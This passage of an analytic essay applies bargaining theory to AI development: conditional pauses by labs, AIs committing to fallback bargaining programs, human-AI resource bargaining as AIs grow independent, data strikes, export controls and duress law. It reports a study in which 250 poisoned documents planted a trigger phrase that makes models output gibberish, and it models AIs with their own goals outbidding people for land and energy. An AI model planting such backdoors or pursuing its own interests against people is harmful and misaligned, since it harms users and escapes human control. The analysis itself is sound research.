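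*Against racing to AGI* describes how the arrangement could become more dangerous over time. If states learned to protect their projects from spies and hackers, rivals could threaten those projects only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend against hardening projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but a state that fears sabotage has an obvious reason to harden its project that way.

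Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. This also affects whether a threat of sabotage is legitimate. If B's project would leave A at 0 instead of −0.4, A would lose by sabotaging it, and the threat would again be like the one in the original example. A state that wants to use sabotage as leverage therefore has a motive to exaggerate what its rival's AI could do.

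### "We will build if you do"

Several 2026 proposals would make one developer's restraint depend on that of others. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support tools for pacing development internationally. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow."

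Other proposals would have one party pause first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company stop capabilities research, move staff to safety and products, and resume training if others don't follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to pause as soon as possible and negotiate with China, resuming only if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

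All of these plans imply that one side will build if the other does. To see when this is a threat, suppose two developers receive the following payoffs from building and pausing.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 0.3, B 0.3 | A −0.1, B 0.4 |
| A builds | A 0.4, B −0.1 | A 0.1, B 0.1 |

If A and B are both building, A's proposal that they both pause is an offer, because B gets 0.3 by accepting and keeps its current 0.1 by refusing. Now suppose A has already paused, as Irving suggests, and B has kept building. If A says it will resume unless B pauses too, A is making a threat relative to the present situation, since B falls from 0.4 to 0.1 if it refuses. But B's 0.4 depends on restraint that A never owed it, so relative to a moralized baseline A is only ending a favour, as long as A has a right to build at all.

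A would also resume building for its own sake, since it gets 0.1 by building and −0.1 by watching B build. But suppose A believed that a second racer mainly made a disaster more likely, so that it would get −0.3 by joining the race. A would then rather stay out, and saying "we will build if you do" would be extortion, because it would serve only to frighten B. Carrying out the threat would also harm people outside the talks. Lifland's plan includes measures to slow China down if the talks fail, and these need their own justification because they could leave China worse off than in an ordinary race.

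Even a sincere offer can favour the side that makes it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination between governments. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. An equal slowdown could preserve that lead, though a rival that disliked the terms could refuse and keep racing. If the law imposed the slowdown, the rival would lose that freedom and would need a say in the law as well as in the agreement. Amodei does ask governments to require other leading companies to take the first step.

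Companies outside an agreement can still shape its terms. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a world without a global pause, in which the leading safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. If their nearest competitor is two months behind, they have two months for safety research, even if they would have preferred more.

A conditional promise may also require nothing of the company that makes it if nobody can tell whether the condition holds. Anthropic's statement depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on promises like this, because they would have to judge ambiguous evidence about how others were responding. US competition law is another obstacle because, according to an article in Lawfare, a court could treat a coordinated pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output.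 In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers pause work on similar models when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the legal risk depends on how firmly they commit to pausing.

### When AIs choose the fallback

AI systems that negotiate over a successor's model spec could settle these conditions before talks begin. In DiGiovanni's model, each AI first chooses a bargaining program, a procedure that can respond to the other side's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise, it would accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Bargaining starts once each AI knows which program the other has committed to. If one is committed to demanding 50 per cent and the other 70 per cent, both carry out their fallbacks.

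This gives each AI a reason to commit early to a harsh fallback. Alice can protect herself by making sure she can't learn of Bob's commitments, because he gains nothing from a commitment that can't influence her. But Bob might do the same, and they could then commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AIs will avoid this by settling on an equilibrium. One precaution he mentions is to put strong norms of impartial bargaining into a model spec that others can audit. Developers could add a norm against choosing a fallback because of the harm it does, though they would still have to agree on which fallbacks it covers.

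The AI might also be a party with its own interests. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain over resources between humanity and a population of AI systems. The model requires only that the AIs act as though they have goals, whatever their inner states. An AI that depends on people for labour, chips or power does badly if cooperation ends. As it learns to do without people, its outside option improves, just as A's does when A can build its own AI.

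Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will give up at most what their cooperation adds to its output. If a quarter is also enough to keep human labour and institutions going, a deal can leave both sides better off only while the AI could produce less than 75 per cent of its full output alone. If people could also make the AI lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of its full output when talks failed, it would agree to give them a quarter until it could produce 85 per cent alone. An AI that could produce its full output alone would agree only if people could make it lose more than 25 per cent, or if it cared about them.

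Greater capability doesn't change the first limit by itself, because it raises what the AI gets with people and without them in the same proportion. But a fixed amount of damage is a smaller share of what a more productive AI can make, so people's ability to do damage may matter less over time.

Meanwhile, people's fallback could get worse. Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from the *no-interaction baseline*, which is how well each side would do if the other did not exist. An AI that outbids people for land and energy can push their fallback below that baseline without attacking anyone. They might then accept a peaceful, efficient agreement that leaves them worse off than they were before AI. This is the same problem as B's lost customers, but with far more at stake. Most would say that people have a right to enough land to live on, even if they have no right to win every auction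 for it.

Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have. The two disagree about whether the AI's goals would allow that. Mohseni also notes that if AI remains a tool, whoever controls it is the stronger party.

People can improve their position by bargaining early. In the model, they halt the development of more independent AI if they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off than the present one. Halting may hurt both sides, and a binding promise about future terms could prevent this. People do best to secure that promise while they can still halt, because a later one would reflect the AI's greater power. Halting is also a credible option, because people would do it to protect what they have.

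Not everyone would necessarily have this leverage. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition drives each group's payoff down to what that group would get without a deal. A small group that controlled the only supply of chips could do well for much longer, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

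## Withholding data, labour or compute

People who could never build an AI can still bargain over one by refusing to help. Developers need data, skilled staff and chips, so anyone who supplies these can attach conditions. Hale would have called every such refusal coercion. Most people think a novelist may refuse to license her books, but they are less comfortable when a country stops selling a metal that hardly anyone else refines.

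Suppose B's project is worth 1 with a supplier's help and dB without it, and the supplier gets nothing if there is no deal. Under Nash's formula, the supplier's share is (1 − dB) / 2, which is half of what B would lose if the supplier refused. A supplier that B can easily replace gets almost nothing, because dB is then close to 1.

### Data strikes and licences

*Data Leverage* (Vincent and colleagues, 2020) examines the power people have over technology companies that depend on their data. In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete data to put pressure on a company. They can stop using a product, or keep using it with privacy tools that hide what they do. Organisers can increase the effect by recruiting the heaviest users, who have the most influence on a system. But deleting data does little to a model already trained on it, so a strike's effect depends partly on whether regulators make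 companies retrain or delete their models.

A strike also needs many participants. Suppose B wants 500,000 books, each by a different author. Losing any one of them would lower the value of B's project by only one ten-millionth, because a model can learn nearly the same things from the others. If the authors bargain separately, they get a total of 0.025 of the weight. If losing all the books at once would lower the project's value by 0.3, the same authors could get 0.15 by bargaining together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for this kind of bargaining. In the United States, however, independent authors who jointly refuse a buyer risk breaking competition law, whereas employees may strike together.

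Publishers and authors can ask for money because copyright gives them something to license. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year to use its articles in AI products. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI companies' data-collecting programs by default for new customers and testing a way for site owners to charge for access.

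The Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to how much bargaining power authors gain by refusing to license their books. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company bought was lawful, and Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained other books. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, but wherever a developer may buy a copy and train on it without permission, an author who refuses a licence deprives the developer of nothing and so has no bargaining power.

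### Refusing to work

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 changed how employers may use AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the strike made generative AI a central issue in the talks, when studios might otherwise have treated it as a management decision. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports that the resulting agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. The writers' agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on their scripts.

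A strike like this fails the purpose test, because writers give up pay every day they stay out in order to change the studios' minds. It also counts as extortion under the refusal test, since writers would have little reason to strike against studios known never to give in. But writers whose contract has expired owe the studios no work, so on a moralized baseline they aren't threatening anyone. Their demands also concerned their own pay, credit and working methods. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the two tests are too strict here than that the strike was extortion.

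Some people refuse work because they object to it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. An engineer who would refuse to work on weapons even if the company didn't change course passes the purpose test.

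### Corrupting data

Artists can also make their work harmful to train on. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, changes a picture in ways that people barely notice. A model trained on enough of these pictures might draw a cat when asked for a dog.

Corrupting training data can do far more damage than withholding it, which removes only what the data would have added. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added 250 corrupted documents to the training data of language models of several sizes. Even the largest, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), then produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Withholding 250 ordinary documents would have made almost no difference to the models. Producing gibberish is a mild fault, though, and a more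 dangerous one might be harder to plant.

Withholding data therefore resembles A's leaving in the running example, and corrupting it resembles A's sabotage. An artist who treats the pictures on her own website to corrupt B's training data has a defence that A lacks, because B is harmed only if it takes pictures she never offered. If she announces the treatment, it deters B from taking the pictures and B can avoid the harm by leaving them alone. If she keeps it secret, it harms B without warning and may also hurt people who use the model and took nothing from her. If she then charged B to learn which pictures to remove, she would be using the harm as leverage. Someone who sells data to B and secretly corrupts it can't use this defence.

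### Export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. But Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres, which a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now restricts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because somebody might pass the chips on.

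The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule on remote access is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, describes the rule as the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best AI models on American chips. A state with that aim wants its rival to go without the chips and isn't asking for anything in return, so the control passes the purpose test.

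Other controls work as bargaining chips. In September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. After trade talks with China, it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year, Caixin reported in *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

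China has paused some of its own controls until the same day. In October 2025, it had tightened its rules on rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as powerful magnets. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its pause of those rules while negotiating a lasting trade deal. China's commerce ministry also linked a pause in its controls on 16 American organisations to the trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both governments have suspended measures that they can bring back, much as A and B did when each could hurt the other.

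A 2024 Chinese notice contains both kinds of control. It banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also generally banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has suspended the general ban until January 27, 2027 but kept the military one. The military ban looks like an attempt to deny goods to a rival, whereas China has been willing to suspend the general ban during negotiations.

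A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the latest suspension showed "goodwill and flexibility". It looks generous compared with the ban, but compared with trade before 2024, China is only returning, for two months, something it had taken away. The developer who offers to stop corrupting its partner's data raises the same baseline problem, although China has a much better claim to its metals than that developer has to its partner's files.

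American policy on individual chips is harder to classify. The government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to a rival's military, so by Berman's reasoning the demand casts doubt on the stated security concern. An official could answer that selling some chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which also serves national security.

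A state can also weaken its leverage by using it, because a customer who fears losing its supply has good reason to pay for a substitute, even an inferior one. An official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200 chips to China by July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). When larger deliveries began in August, China was approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese chips had already taken over much of the market.

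Both governments also control what companies abroad may sell. The American rule can prevent a data centre in Malaysia from renting its computers to a Chinese customer. China's suspended rules would cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A government that blocks a sale between two foreign companies is doing more than withholding its own property, though either state can say that it attached the condition when the goods left its territory.

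### When a lawful refusal counts as duress

Courts rarely treat a lawful refusal to supply as duress, even when the customer has no other supplier. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was a small business that sold almost only plane tickets to and from Pakistan, and Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) was the only airline on those routes. Some travel agents claimed that PIA owed them commission. In September 2012, PIA cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60 and gave notice that it would end their contract, both of which it had a right to do. To stay in business, Times Travel signed a new contract in which it gave up any claim to the unpaid commission.

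Times Travel later asked the courts to cancel that agreement. It had to show that PIA's pressure was illegitimate, that the pressure had caused it to sign, and that it had no reasonable alternative. Nobody disputed the last two points. All five judges agreed that a threat to do something lawful can be illegitimate, as it often is in blackmail. *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress* quotes Lord Atkin, who said in a 1937 case that a person in such cases has to justify "not the threat, but the demand".

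Times Travel still lost. Lord Hodge, writing for four of the judges, found that English courts had recognised this kind of duress in two situations. In one, someone exploits their knowledge of a crime committed by the victim or someone close to them. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses "reprehensible means" to make the claimant vulnerable and get them to drop the claim. PIA had used its ordinary contractual rights and honestly believed that it didn't owe the money, so its conduct was not reprehensible. Lord Hodge added that English law has no general rule against unequal bargaining power and that courts will rarely find this kind of duress in commercial negotiations.

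Lord Burrows reached the same result by a different test. He would find the demand unjustified only if the supplier had both deliberately created or increased the customer's vulnerability and acted in bad faith. In a case like this one, bad faith means that the supplier doesn't believe it has a defence to the claim it wants the customer to drop. PIA did believe it had a defence, so Times Travel's claim failed.

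The case shows that dependence alone counts for little. Times Travel met one half of Wertheimer's test, because it had no reasonable choice, but the court found nothing wrong with what PIA did. A chip supplier that demanded some of the weight in an AI's objective would probably be even safer from a claim of duress, because Lord Burrows's idea of bad faith suits a dispute over an existing debt, and a supplier asking for better terms in future doesn't claim to be owed them already.

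Market power matters more in competition law. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice considered when a dominant company must let a competitor use something it owns. The competitor has to show that it can't do without access, that a refusal would probably eliminate it as a competitor, and that the owner has no objective justification for refusing. A few cloud providers also build AI models, so a developer might be asking a competitor for computing power. But the developer would have to show that it had no realistic alternative, not just that moving to another provider would be expensive.

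### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Between states, a refusal to trade can count as coercion because of its purpose. Under the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), economic coercion occurs when a non-EU country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state take, change or drop a particular decision, or to stop it from doing so, and thereby interferes in its "legitimate sovereign choices". A measure can be an omission, so withholding a mineral could qualify even if the country has no duty to sell it.

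This test looks at the purpose of the pressure but adds moral conditions. The EU must consider how severe the pressure is, whether it forms part of a pattern, whether the other country has an internationally recognised "legitimate concern", and whether that country first tried in good faith to settle the dispute. A country could point to such a concern if it withheld chips until a European developer allowed safety inspections, but it would struggle to do so if it wanted the EU to drop a tax.

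The European Commission examines a case, normally within four months, and then the member states vote on whether there has been coercion. If they find coercion, the Commission first tries to negotiate. It may restrict trade only as a last resort, and the restrictions may do no more harm than the EU has suffered. The EU would then be using economic harm to change another country's policy, which is what it objects to. The EU's defence is that it is only trying to stop pressure that the other side started.

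The EU had never used the instrument by October 2026, according to *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site China.com. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for its use in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. Trump withdrew that threat within days. In September, he threatened to restrict trade with the EU after it proposed making Canada an associate member, as Euractiv's *Trump droht der EU wegen ihres „feindlichen“ Plans zur Assoziierung mit Kanada* (2026) reports. The September threat fits the definition closely, because the EU is plainly entitled to choose its own associates.

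The voting rule helps explain why the EU hesitates. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, examines 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. Even the broadest affected only seven countries, but a finding of coercion needs the votes of at least 15, so unaffected countries have to risk retaliation to help the others. The paper proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states control the response.

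France and Germany have asked for a faster tool, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, reply that the EU already has the tools it needs against coercion and lacks only the political will to use them. If they are right, the instrument now does little to deter coercion, because a country pressuring one or two members can expect the others to hold back.

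### One demand, three suppliers

Suppose an author, a cloud provider and a state each tell B that they will supply what it needs only in return for some weight in its AI's objective. All three would get nothing without a deal.

| Supplier | B's fallback without it | Supplier's share |
|---|---|---|
| One author | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| Cloud provider, before B chooses one | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| The same provider, after B has built its system around it | 0.4 | 0.30 |
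| State with the only source of a material | 0 | 0.50 |

The author's demand is harmless because B can train on other books, and her refusal leaves it almost exactly where it would have been if she had never written anything. Even if she joins 500,000 others and they get 0.15 between them, B loses only what they would have contributed. This changes if she has already licensed the book to B for ten years and threatens to withdraw it after B has trained on it, because she would then be taking away something B was owed under the contract.

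The cloud provider's demand is also fair while B can choose among several companies. With few competitors, the provider gains more from the same demand, but B still has no right to any one supplier's computers. Prior dependence makes a bigger difference. Once B has built its system around one provider, moving might take a year, and the provider's share rises from 0.05 to 0.30 although it contributes no more than before.

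Gauthier's proviso gives a reason to disregard that increase. If the provider had never existed, B would have built its system with a competitor and would have a fallback of 0.9. A mediator could therefore use 0.9 as B's fallback and give the provider 0.05. This seems right if the provider promised stable terms to attract B. It is less clearly right if B knowingly accepted the risk in return for a large discount, because B would then keep the discount and escape the risk. The provider may also have bought machines that only B can use, in which case each could exploit the other's dependence.

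The state gets the most, and the proviso doesn't obviously reduce its share. If the material exists nowhere else, B would have had nothing without that country, so B's fallback is zero. On this reasoning the state may claim 0.50, however badly B needs the material. The result changes if the state gained its position by driving foreign refiners out of business, since B could otherwise have bought from them.

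The purpose of the refusal matters too. A state that would withhold the material from B whatever B offered isn't using it to gain influence, though it still needs a good reason for refusing if many people depend on the material. A state that would sell if B met its demands is using the refusal as leverage. Such a state has a better case for demanding safeguards against misuse of the AI than for demanding that the AI promote its foreign policy, especially if the AI will serve another country's population.

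In most countries, private companies would mine the material and sell it to B at the market price if the government let them. Without the export ban, B's fallback might then be 0.9, and most of the state's 0.50 would come from its power to stop willing companies from selling. Whether using that power counts as withholding the state's own property depends on who owns the material in the ground, and on how far a government may restrict its citizens' trade to gain influence abroad.
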